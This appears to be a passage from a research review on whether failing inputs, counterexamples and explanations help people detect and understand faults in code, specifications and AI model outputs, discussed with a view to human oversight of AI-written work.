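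The compiler's messages were also a weak baseline, because some of them pointed to the wrong code. One program should have added up a list of numbers, but returned an empty list instead of 0 when it reached the end. The compiler treated that line as correct and reported the error on another one. For a second program, it reported the error in the wrong function, because the faulty helper function had passed its type check. When Seidel and colleagues used the traces to predict where the errors were in a larger set of student programs, they found the right place about 70% of the time, 21 percentage points more often than the compiler.

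Other displays have also worked better than compiler messages. *ChameleonIDE Untangling Type Errors Through Interactive Visualization and Exploration* reports that programmers fixed type errors more effectively with an interactive view of the reasoning behind an error than with ordinary text messages, especially on harder tasks. The trace's advantage in the exam may therefore come as much from the poor quality of the messages as from the failing input.

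### AI-written tests against AI-written hints

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) compared failing tests with hints in a Python course, using 6,693 submissions from 215 students. After a failed submission, a student received a test that the program should fail, a short hint about why it was failing, or no AI feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests and hints for each student's program. Every student also saw which of the instructor's tests had passed.

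Students who got hints had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving a problem as students who got no AI feedback (p = 0.004). Students who got AI-written tests had only about 1.2 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The next submission improved about equally often in all three conditions (31% of cases without AI feedback, 33% with a test and 35% with a hint). Heickal and Lan describe all these results as associations, because feedback appeared only after a failure and so depended on how students were doing.

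Only 66% of the tests exposed a fault in the student's program and passed on the instructor's solution. Another 24% failed on both, so a student could have been looking for a fault that didn't exist. The remaining 10% exposed no fault. The hints looked much better, with 92.5% of a sample of 442 rated helpful, but the rater was another language model, GPT-4.1. The comparison is therefore partly between unreliable tests and fairly reliable hints. The course could have removed the bad tests by running each one on the instructor's solution first, though overseers seldom have such a solution.

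Invalid tests don't seem to be the whole explanation, since even students who received valid tests did not need fewer further submissions. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a correct counterexample. The tests also gave only an input and the expected output, so students had to run their own programs to see the actual output.

Two other classroom studies showed failing tests to all students and gave some of them AI-written hints as well. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) covered web programming exercises that students solved within 30 minutes. Students with hints took 11% to 19% less time, depending on the hint's format. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), a later study of three rounds of such hints, had mixed results. Longer hints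 were followed by worse next attempts, possibly because harder errors call for longer hints.

### From the failure to the fault

Someone who sees a program fail still has to find the cause. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of debugging to the steps between seeing a failure and forming a concrete, testable explanation. According to *Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* (2024), students at several institutions reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them. With Cunha's location hint, students didn't have to do the harder part. Cunha and colleagues cite an experiment with Prolog, another logic-based language, in which just highlighting suspicious patterns in the code also improved students' immediate performance.

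How much a failing input helps may therefore depend on how easily people can follow it to the fault. In an automaton, they can follow the arrows from the first state, one symbol at a time, to the state where the string ends. A student in D'Antoni's experiment described correcting the drawing this way. Seidel's traces end at the two values that clash. In Hao's study, the message with the failing input also included the name of the function under test, which narrowed the search within a few hundred lines of code.

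An Alloy specification has no such path because it is a single logical statement about a whole situation. A diagram that breaks the rule does not show which part of the statement wrongly allowed it, so a student has to evaluate the expression piece by piece, in a language they first saw less than an hour earlier. This would explain why counterexamples saved time for students drawing automata but had no measurable effect for students repairing Alloy specifications.

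The explanation is plausible but untested, because the trials also differ in their tasks, comparison groups and students. Giving students a path to follow doesn't always help, either. Cunha and colleagues describe a Python experiment by Reis and others in which students who saw visual traces alongside the tests understood the problems less well, and only next-step hints improved immediate performance.

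### Repairing homework and overseeing AI

In most of these studies, students were debugging their own work. They knew what they had meant to write, and a failing input could remind them of a case they had forgotten. An overseer of AI-written code has no such memory. The experiments by Seidel and Cunha are closer to oversight because participants worked on faulty material that someone else had written. But the programs and specifications were only a few lines long. Finding a fault takes longer in a large program, so accurate information about its location might help even more there.

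Most participants were also beginners, and experienced programmers may benefit more from a failing input. But experience doesn't remove the difficulty, since professionals in Böhme's study still wrote faulty patches.

Accurate error locations are easier to supply in an experiment than in practice. Cunha's team knew where each error was because they had designed the tasks around it. An overseer of AI-written code would depend on a tool or another model to guess where the error is, and a wrong guess can waste time, as it can with OCaml's messages. The overseer can often confirm a failing input by running the program, but has to understand the code to check a highlighted line.

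The biggest difference between these studies and oversight is that almost everyone in the studies knew the work was wrong. Cunha's control group knew it from the first screen, and participants in the other experiments were at least told that each failed attempt was wrong or that the program was faulty. An overseer often doesn't know whether there is any error at all. In that case, a hint like "Look at line 40" only raises a suspicion of an error, whereas a failing input whose output is plainly wrong proves that there is one. An aid that didn't help people repair faults in Cunha's trial could therefore still be the best one for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

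Overseers may not need to do the repair themselves, because they can send the failing input to the AI system that wrote the code and ask for a new version. They then have to judge whether the new version fixes the fault or only handles that input.

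## Does a failing input work better with an explanation beside it?

An overseer can use a failing input to prove that something is wrong and an explanation to understand why. In several studies that combined the two, people usually liked having both, but only one controlled experiment found that they fixed clearly more bugs that way.

### Summaries of machine-written tests

Software can write tests in large numbers, but people often struggle to read them. EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for programs in the language Java, produced these lines for a class (a unit of Java code) named Option:

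```java
Option option0 = new Option("", "1W|^");
assertEquals("1W|^", option0.getDescription());
assertEquals("", option0.getKey());
```

The first line creates an option with an empty name and a string of random characters as its description. The other two are assertions, which make the test fail if a result differs from the expected value. A reader who doesn't know the class can't tell what behaviour the test is meant to check, or whether the expected values are right.

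Panichella, Panichella and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, built a tool that adds comments to such tests. It fills in ready-made sentences with names from the code and a record of which lines ran, so it needs no language model. For the test above, it adds roughly this:

| Where the comment appears | Content, shortened |
|---|---|
| Above the class | Option describes a single option and stores its description, type, number of arguments and so on |
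| Above the test | The test runs about 3% of the statements in the class |
| Above the first line | The test creates an option with an empty name and the given description |
| Above the last line | The test checks that the key is empty, and the option's name is not missing (null) |

The researchers tried the tool on 30 people. Seven were professional developers and the rest were students or researchers. Each person worked on two Java classes of about 60 lines, one for lists of whole numbers and one for fractions. Each contained five planted bugs of a kind that few tests detect. Participants had up to 45 minutes per class and saw the summaries for only one class.

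| Class | Median bugs fixed without summaries | Median bugs fixed with summaries | p-value | Chance that a random participant with summaries fixed more than one without (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.014 | 76% |
| Fractions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | below 0.01 | 78% |

The paper's headline claim that developers find twice as many bugs with summaries is true only for the fractions class. For lists, the median rose by half. About 30% of participants with summaries fixed all five list bugs, and nobody without them did.

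None of these tests failed at the start, however, because EvoSuite has no specification and records whatever the program currently does as the expected result. For the faulty underscore function, it might write a test that expects True for "aa_bb_cc". That test would pass, so the overseer would see the failing input with nothing to mark it as a failure. Panichella and colleagues warned participants about this and told them to check the assertions, but didn't reveal how many bugs there were or where. That makes the experiment closer to oversight than most of the classroom trials, in which students already knew their work was wrong.

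The summaries didn't change the tests, and the tests that participants handed in covered about as much code with summaries as without. So the gain probably came from r in the formula f × r, the chance of recognising a wrong result. A comment such as "accepts three words joined by underscores" would make the mistake about "aa_bb_cc" much easier to spot. But the summaries also described the class itself, so they may have helped people by making the code easier to read. Panichella and colleagues left the question of which parts of the summaries helped to future work.

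Language models can now write more fluent summaries. *Assertion-Aware Test Code Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models' summaries of 91 Java tests and found that telling the model what the assertions meant was especially important for accuracy. The study graded the summaries but did not measure whether they helped people find bugs.

### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

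A model checker is a program that searches the possible runs of a modelled system for one that breaks the specification. When it finds one, it typically prints a long logical formula followed by the values of the system's variables at each moment. Even engineers may be unable to read this counterexample.

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, tested their tool for explaining counterexamples with 13 engineers at the German company Bosch, all of whom had some experience of formal verification. The engineers first analysed the raw verification output for a simple airbag system. They then watched a video about the tool and analysed an explained counterexample for a power steering system. The explanation identified, in near-ordinary English, the two conflicting requirements and the components they belonged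 to. It also showed that one steering channel was "Passive" when it should have been "Master".

| Result (of 13 engineers) | Raw output, airbag | Explained counterexample, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had understood it | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the clashing requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason for the clash | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a right fix | 4 | 9 |

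The last two rows count only engineers who had identified at least some of the clashing requirements.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. By the second task, the engineers had practised on one counterexample and watched more training material. A second group that saw raw output both times would have shown how much practice alone helped. Alternatively, half the engineers could have received the explanation with the airbag task and the raw output with the steering task. The engineers also knew that the tool came from their own company, which may have made their opinions more favourable, although they answered anonymously.

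The design worked against the explanation, because the steering system was harder and the researchers had highlighted the clashing requirements in the raw output, which a model checker wouldn't do. The correct reasons and fixes are also better evidence than the opinions, since politeness could make the engineers' opinions more favorable but couldn't help them repair a specification. Still, 13 people is a very small sample. Even if every engineer who found all the clashing requirements the first time did so again, a rise from four to nine would have a p-value of about 0.06.

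Researchers have since begun to use language models for the same job. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which Moreira and Campos gave a model the broken requirement and the counterexample and had it explain the failure to designers without formal training. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports on two small groups, including ethicists and lawyers, who had to repair conflicting rules for a machine's behaviour. They resolved every problem within 25 minutes with AI help, but only half without it. Two groups are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the repairs may have come from the model's suggestions.

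### A failing input next to a passing one

A very similar input that works can also serve as an explanation, because a programmer can compare the two inputs to learn why one fails. If the program always behaves the same way on the same input, and the two inputs differ in only one respect, that difference must be what triggers the failure.

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary map service that gives wrong directions from New York to an address on Boulevard René Lévesque in Montreal. The cause could be the accents, the length of the route, roadworks on a bridge, or the use of a city as the start and a street address as the destination. Testing a few similar routes rules out all of these.

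| Route | Directions | What this eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| New York to a Toronto address | Wrong | The accents, because the Toronto address has none |
| Boston to the Montreal address | Wrong | The bridge on the way from New York |
| Toronto to the Montreal address | Right | The mixture of a city with a street address |
| Vancouver to the Montreal address | Right | The length of the route |

Every failing route crosses the US-Canada border, and no passing route does. Comparing the program's steps then shows that only the failing run calls a function that converts distances to metric units.

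The method can also correct for a misleading error message. In a real bug that Johnson and colleagues describe, a Java library failed to read `0Xfade`, a number in base 16. The error arose in code that examines the last letter, so a programmer might waste time adding a rule for "e". But the library accepts `0xfade`, which differs only in its lowercase x, so the fault must be in how the library reads the prefix.

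Holmes is a tool that makes small changes to a failing input and looks for the closest variants that pass. In an experiment, 37 people, 34 of them students, each debugged six real bugs from a Java library, three with Holmes and three with only the standard tools. Everyone had a failing test for every bug, so the experiment measures what the similar passing tests and the records of each run add to a failing test.

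| Outcome | Failing test and standard tools | With Holmes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the cause | 88 of 110 (80%) | 96 of 112 (86%) |
| Correct repair, where the researchers recorded one | 80 of 86 (93%) | 80 of 83 (96%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For identifying causes, the reported p-value is 0.17, and a rough 95% interval runs from 4 percentage points worse with Holmes to 16 points better. The repair figures leave out 53 tasks. If all of those were failures, the success rates would be 71% with Holmes and 73% without. People took longer with Holmes on five of the six bugs, though by only a few seconds on one of them.

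Holmes relies on the right answer staying the same after a small change to the input, and often it doesn't. For example, the underscore function should return False for "aa_bb_cc" but True for "aa_bbcc". If Holmes started from the first input and deleted the second underscore, it would still test for False and report another failure. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also reviewed 330 real bugs to see how often the method would be useful. They could judge only 139, and thought it would help with 76 of those.

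Near-miss pairs are harder to build for AI systems that answer in prose. If a tenant's question changes from a monthly tenancy to a fixed-term one, the correct advice may change too. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the overseer would also have to ask each question several times to be sure the edit changed the answer.

### What developers say helps them

Programmers themselves ask for material that lets them reproduce a failure. Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed experienced developers from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and analysed 130 consistent responses. Among developers who had used a given item in a bug report, the following shares put it in their top three for usefulness:

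| Item in the bug report | Share |
|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the failure | 83% |
| Stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when a program failed) | 57% |
| Test cases | 51% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% |
| Summary | 13% |

"Summary" here means the short title of a bug report, so the low figure isn't evidence against fuller summaries like Panichella's. The questionnaire didn't list an explanation of the cause as an option, so the survey doesn't show whether developers would prefer an explanation to a test case.

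The developers also said that bad examples slowed them down. Of those who had encountered errors in the steps to reproduce, 79% counted these errors among the three problems that delayed them most. People who report bugs said test cases were the hardest item to supply.

These are preferences, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Bettenburg and colleagues also analysed 150,000 bug reports and found that those with stack traces were more likely to end in a fix. But crashes may be easier to fix than vague complaints, and someone who can supply a stack trace may write a better report in other ways. In the Holmes experiment, 17 of the 37 participants found some part of Holmes's output more useful than the standard tool's and only five found it less useful, yet the participants as a group repaired no more bugs with it.

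### AI-written explanations of failures

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar gap in a randomised experiment on AI-written error messages. They gave 103 people a short faulty Python program and up to three attempts to fix it. Participants saw either Python's own error message, a short AI rewrite with a hint about the repair, or a longer AI rewrite that explained the likely cause.

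| Message | Less skilled participants who fixed the program | More skilled participants who fixed it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 60% |
| Short AI rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 71% |
| Longer AI rewrite | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 73% |

Participants rated the short rewrite as clearer and less demanding than Python's message, but the researchers found no statistically significant improvement in repairs. The experiment was too small to rule out an improvement. Pooling the two rewrites gives a gain of 12 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 7 points worse to 31 points better. The rewrites came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a current model might do better.

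The clearest hint of a benefit comes from one program where Python's error message pointed to the wrong line and the rewritten messages identified the right one. Among the more skilled participants, two of six fixed the program with Python's message, compared with nine of 11 with a rewrite. The groups are tiny, but the result is consistent with Seidel's experiment, where some compiler messages were misleading in the same way.

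Other studies measured only opinions. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), about 80% of developers agreed that AI explanations of failed automated builds and tests were helpful. Given the results for Holmes and for the rewritten messages, this is weak evidence that the explanations led to more or better repairs.

Language models can also give a wrong explanation of a real failure. The tools of Panichella and Kaleeswaran had much less room for this error because they built their text by fixed rules from the program's run or the model checker's output. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged with and without a language model. Some who used a model got stuck in "hallucination loops", following wrong advice that could never have led to a fix. Programmers without AI help solved more tasks correctly, although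 the researchers treat this comparison as only a rough measure.

Giving the model better input reduces the problem. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested three models on real bugs with 93 combinations of code, tests, error messages and other debugging information, and found that the quality of the explanations depended on which information the model received. Higher-scoring explanations also went with repairs that passed more often. But an overseer with a single explanation doesn't know its score. None of these experiments compared people who had a failing test and a wrong explanation with people who had only the failing test.

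A real failing input could make a wrong explanation more convincing. Suppose a model explains that the underscore function accepts "aa_bb_cc" because it checks only the first two words. That is false, but it fits the failing input. To expose the mistake, the overseer needs a second input that the function would handle differently if the explanation were true. One such input is "aa_bb_99", which the function rejects but would accept if it checked only the first two words.

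## Do people see the whole fault, or only the case they were shown?

An overseer who sees that the underscore function wrongly accepts "a_b_c" still has to work out what else it gets wrong. They might conclude that it fails only on strings of exactly three words, which is too narrow because it also accepts "a_b_c_d". Or they might conclude that it fails on any string with more than one underscore, which is too broad because it correctly rejects "a__b". Too narrow a conclusion leads to patches that leave part of the fault in place, while too broad a conclusion leads people to distrust or rewrite work that is fine.

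### Banning short loops and missing long ones

*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the size of a counterexample affects how far people generalise from it. The participants were about 60 students in a logic course at Brown University, who used Alloy, the specification language from Cunha's trial.

The students had written a specification for reference counting, a method of freeing computer memory. The program counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when the count reaches zero. The method fails if cells refer to each other in a cycle. Suppose cell A refers to B and B refers to A, and the rest of the program no longer uses either. Both counts stay at one, so the program never frees the cells. A single cell that refers to itself causes the same problem.

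The students looked at counterexamples of this kind and had to write a constraint that bans cycles. A correct answer was:

```
all s:State | all m:HeapCell | m not in m.^(s.references)
```

The expression after `not in` is the set of all cells reachable from m by following one or more references, so the line requires that no cell can reach itself. Without the `^`, it would ban only cells that refer directly to themselves.

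One group saw only minimal counterexamples, and the other saw only maximal ones, which contain as many facts as the size limit allows. Many students found this output frustrating and switched back to ordinary Alloy.

| Outcome | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Finished with the special output | 7 | 15 |
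| Banned cycles of every length | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Made an unrelated, incorrect change | 1 | 8 |

A minimal case could plausibly lead people to make the narrow repair. The smallest cycle is one cell with an arrow to itself. It breaks both the rule "no cell may refer to itself" and the rule "no cell may reach itself", and the first, narrower rule is easier to think of. Removing everything the failure doesn't need also removes any sign that longer cycles fail. A two-cell cycle is minimal as well, since deleting either arrow removes the cycle, so a tool could show one example of each and keep both small.

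But these results don't show that minimal counterexamples caused the narrow repairs. Four in five students switched out of the minimal group, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or able. Danas and colleagues report no results for the students who switched, so we can't compare minimal counterexamples with ordinary ones. Even if we ignore the switching, the difference between 3 of 7 and 2 of 15 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.27).

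Some students in the maximal group also seem to have overlooked cycles that their example showed. The first example they saw included cycles of two and three cells, yet of the seven students who restricted cycles at all, five banned only self-references. The researchers suspect that the drawing made the other cycles harder to notice. Three self-references stood out on the screen, while Alloy drew each two-cell cycle as a single line with a small arrowhead at either end, and readers had to trace the longer cycles from cell to cell.

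### Highlighting more of the specification, or less

The same researchers compared two ways of highlighting the statements behind a surprising result. One highlights an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of statements that can't all be true. The other, provenance, highlights the statements that make a particular fact true or false in one example.

In the students' exercise, a cat called Kitty Bacon had a club that was supposed to consist of his friends, their friends and so on, but the specification excluded Kitty Bacon himself. The best repair was to add him to the club's definition. The core highlighted that definition, the definition of a cat's connections, and a rule that no cat is its own friend. The provenance output highlighted less and left out the rule about friendship.

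| Change chosen | Unsatisfiable core (28 students) | Provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Club definition (correct) | 22 | 23 |
| Definition of connections (damages an earlier part of the exercise) | 0 | 6 |
| Friendship rule (incorrect) | 1 | 0 |
| No change | 5 | 6 |

The difference in correct repairs could be due to chance. The six damaging changes are harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.03), although this is the most striking of several possible comparisons. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlight made students think about how a change would affect the rest of the specification.

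Online crowd workers gave the opposite result. They read short sets of rules in plain English and had to identify the rule that forbade a given situation. For an address book, 25 of 46 workers got it right with provenance, compared with 9 of 49 with the core. For a grade book, 32 of 44 got it right with provenance, compared with 23 of 53 with the core. These figures cover only the roughly 60% of workers who did well enough in training.

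Both results make sense if a narrow highlight helps people find a rule and a wider one helps them change it without breaking something else. This is only a guess, because the students and the workers also had different training and read different material.

### Adding cases from the other side of the line

In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) studied generalisation more directly. They recruited 848 people online, showed them examples that followed hidden rules, and tested whether they had worked out the rules. One scenario, a family dinner held by imaginary creatures called blobs, had four rules, including that exactly two blobs had to cook and that no blob could have more than one child.

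Most groups browsed 12 examples. They then judged whether eight new examples followed the rules, and anyone who made a mistake got a second round of browsing and testing. Some groups saw only valid examples. In others, four of the 12 were labelled invalid, and each broke exactly one of the four rules. The table compares the two groups, of about 30 people each, that saw one example at a time.

| Scenario | First test, valid examples only | First test, valid and invalid examples | Perfect first tests, valid only | Perfect first tests, valid and invalid |
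|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% | 1 | 8 |
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% | 1 | 9 |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% | 4 | 5 |

People who saw invalid examples scored higher in all three scenarios, but the gain was statistically significant only for the family dinner (p = 0.001). Showing three or six valid examples at once made no clear difference. Those groups scored between 68% and 72%, similar to people who saw valid examples one by one.

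The second tests look less favourable to invalid examples. People who had seen only valid examples improved to between 76% and 78%, while the mixed groups' averages barely changed. But people with perfect scores didn't take the second test, so the mixed groups' averages left out their best performers.

The first two scenarios had the same logical structure. The researchers had only replaced singing to another blob with being its parent, and eating with cooking. Yet the invalid examples raised the average by 15 points in one scenario and eight in the other. People already expect that nobody can be their own ancestor, but two blobs might well sing to each other. How far an overseer generalises from a failure probably also depends on what they already know about the subject.

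In the feeding ritual, 30 of 224 participants inferred rules from an irrelevant detail, the blobs' positions on the screen. One concluded that blobs at the bottom couldn't sing to blobs at the top.

The design drew on psychological research into contrasting cases, examples that differ systematically. As Dyer and colleagues recount, Gibson and Gibson showed in 1955 that people learn by noticing how such examples differ in structure, and later classroom studies found that students learn better when they see alternatives side by side. But in the online experiment, just putting more examples on the screen didn't help. The examples on a page often differed in several ways at once, so the contrast may not have pointed to any particular rule.

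One version made the contrast explicit with a button that turned an invalid example into a very similar valid one. The group with this button did significantly worse than the valid-only group on the second test for the feeding ritual. It had the best scores on space travel, the most complicated of the three scenarios, but the differences between groups there weren't significant. The researchers also listened to six students think aloud. On a still harder scenario about a town, the two students who had the button found rules with less frustration than the others. One of them switched repeatedly between an example where a teacher lived next to the school and one where the teacher didn't, until the rule became clear.

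None of the displays made people significantly better at picking the true rules from a list. People may have learned to sort new cases without being able to say what they had learned. Sorting new cases is the more useful skill for an overseer who has to predict where a system will fail, but the overseer may need to state the flaw to get anyone to fix it.

The experiment is about learning rules, not judging AI, but overseers face a similar imbalance. Alloy normally shows only valid examples, and a list of AI failures leaves out the cases the AI handled correctly. People who see only one kind of case have to guess where the boundary is. If the result carries over, a report on a system's failures should include similar inputs that the system handles correctly.

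### Why people stop too early or go too far

An experiment by Wason (1960), reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, shows how a guess can survive many tests. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set followed it. The rule was that the numbers go up. Only six people found it without first announcing a wrong rule.

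Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, as it will be for every set that fits the guess, because all of them also fit the broader rule. Only a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is too narrow.

A student who thinks only self-references cause trouble is in the same position. Every self-reference they test will fail, which seems to confirm the idea, and they will discover the longer cycles only by testing something their description excludes. If a description is too broad, the overseer has to do the opposite and keep trying inputs that fit it until one works.

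*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that students consistently tried to disprove a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used another strategy when they also had to come up with it. An overseer may therefore try harder to disprove a colleague's description of a flaw than their own.

Explaining can lead people to describe things too broadly. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Some people had to explain aloud why each vehicle might belong to its category, and the others said what they were thinking. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise the answers. They could also notice that one category seemed to suit cold climates and the other warm ones.

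For some participants, two of the ten vehicles broke the climate pattern. Of those who explained, 52% never sorted all ten correctly in up to 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm. In a second experiment, 164 people learned who donated to charity, and explaining again increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions.

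The cause seems to be the same tendency that makes explaining useful. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, argue that explaining leads learners to look for unifying patterns. In the vehicle experiment, people who explained learned the climate features better and the individual colours worse. Flaws in AI models often have exceptions. For example, a model that is weak at long multiplication still gets many products right. An overseer who concludes that it can't multiply may stop noticing the correct answers.

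These participants came up with their own explanations, so the results may not apply to people who read one. But readers can misunderstand explanations too. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's written reasoning and tried to infer which steps had influenced which others. They were right 29% of the time on average, a little above chance, and nobody scored above 50%.

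### Describing a model's flaw from its failures

Researchers have built tools that search a model's mistakes for groups of similar ones, often called slices. A tool might find a group of snowy photos in which a self-driving car's vision system missed many stop signs. A person then looks at the photos and describes what they have in common. The company may act on that description, for example by collecting more snowy photos or keeping the car off snowy roads.

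Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether such descriptions were true. Fifteen computing students who knew some machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos that had been run through a model for detecting objects such as trains, giraffes or broccoli. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, had made some of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each group, the students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on.

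The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description and found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. They ran the model on these photos and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that type of object.

| Source of the photos | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
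| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. People found both tools' groups easier to describe than random mistakes, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photos, compared with nine for random mistakes. But descriptions that fitted more photos were not more likely to be correct. When a description of a tool's group fitted at least 15 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups.

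The way the tools select photos can explain this. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, with or without snow. Among 1,000 photos of trains in snow, it will miss about 300. A tool that groups similar-looking mistakes could easily pick out 20 of these, and anyone who saw them would blame the snow. The group leaves out the 700 or so snowy trains that the model found, which would show that snow isn't the cause.

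People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' groups, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups. An overseer who writes down one pattern may therefore be choosing among several that fit the same failures.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve counter-evidence, meaning examples that fit a person's description but contradict the conclusion. Several of their participants asked for something similar, including one who wanted to pull up other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The study didn't test whether retrieving counter-evidence would help.

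Searching through many possible groups adds another source of false patterns. With ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long or contains a number, there are 960 ways to define a group by three of them. If each group had a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by luck, a search would turn up about 48 false alarms. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a test of language models in which a search found a group, defined by three properties of the text, with a 93% error rate. The paper treats such groups as unconfirmed candidates and warns that the search doesn't show that each property explains the errors.

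Much of the newer work doesn't measure whether people draw true conclusions about a model's faults. *HiBug2* (2025) reports which of two tools four practitioners preferred, and *CLEAR* (2025) reports a survey of 12 users about how useful its tool was. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied how to group a model's errors with less human labelling, and got competitive accuracy on several groups with 2% to 10% of the available labels. That could reduce the work needed to use these tools.

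The failures that reach an overseer may also be a biased sample. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Newer models failed much less often, but users still gave no overt sign in most of the cases where they did fail. A company that collects failing examples from complaints would miss most of these failures, and might describe the flaw users notice instead of the one that affects them most.

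### Predicting failures from a written pattern

Developers can describe the pattern behind a model's failures to people instead of showing them the raw failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. "Hard problems" may have high coverage but a low error ratio, so it would warn people about many problems the model gets right. A narrower pattern, such as "three-step problems about trains", may have a high error ratio but cover almost none of the errors.

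The team used 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill, and counted a skill as a failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5. For GPT-3.5, five skills qualified and together accounted for 37.6% of the errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one qualified, and it accounted for 11.2%. Other ways of grouping the problems might account for more errors, but on these figures, someone who had learned every pattern would have no warning of most errors.

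To test whether people could be taught where GPT-3.5 fails, the researchers asked 20 participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail (p = 0.0009).

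The average doesn't show some large losses. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. This is also overgeneralising, but from a summary rather than an example. Still, people didn't apply the descriptions to everything. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure patterns.

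There was no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time. An earlier study by Mozannar and others, which used the same descriptions, found no improvement in people's accuracy when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust the model and still not know the answer. An overseer who can reject the output or pass it to a specialist would benefit more from the warning.

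### Making people review one decision at a time

A structured procedure can also help people find more faults. The US Army developed the after-action review, in which a team discusses what should have happened, what did happen and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted it for reviewing an AI system that played a strategy game.

The 65 participants knew this kind of game but had never taken a course in AI. All of them saw the same diagram of the moves the system had considered and the results it predicted. The diagram contained ten known bugs, such as a prediction that two soldiers would appear when the only building could produce one. A coin toss decided who used the review procedure. Those who did had to say what the system had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish each row of the diagram before starting the next, and they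 could also label the problems they found.

| Average per person | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (how far reports matched real bugs) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. But people who used the procedure still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and most of what they reported didn't match any of the bugs. They also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of the gain. Because both groups had the same explanation, the result suggests that an explanation helps more when people have a method for going through it.

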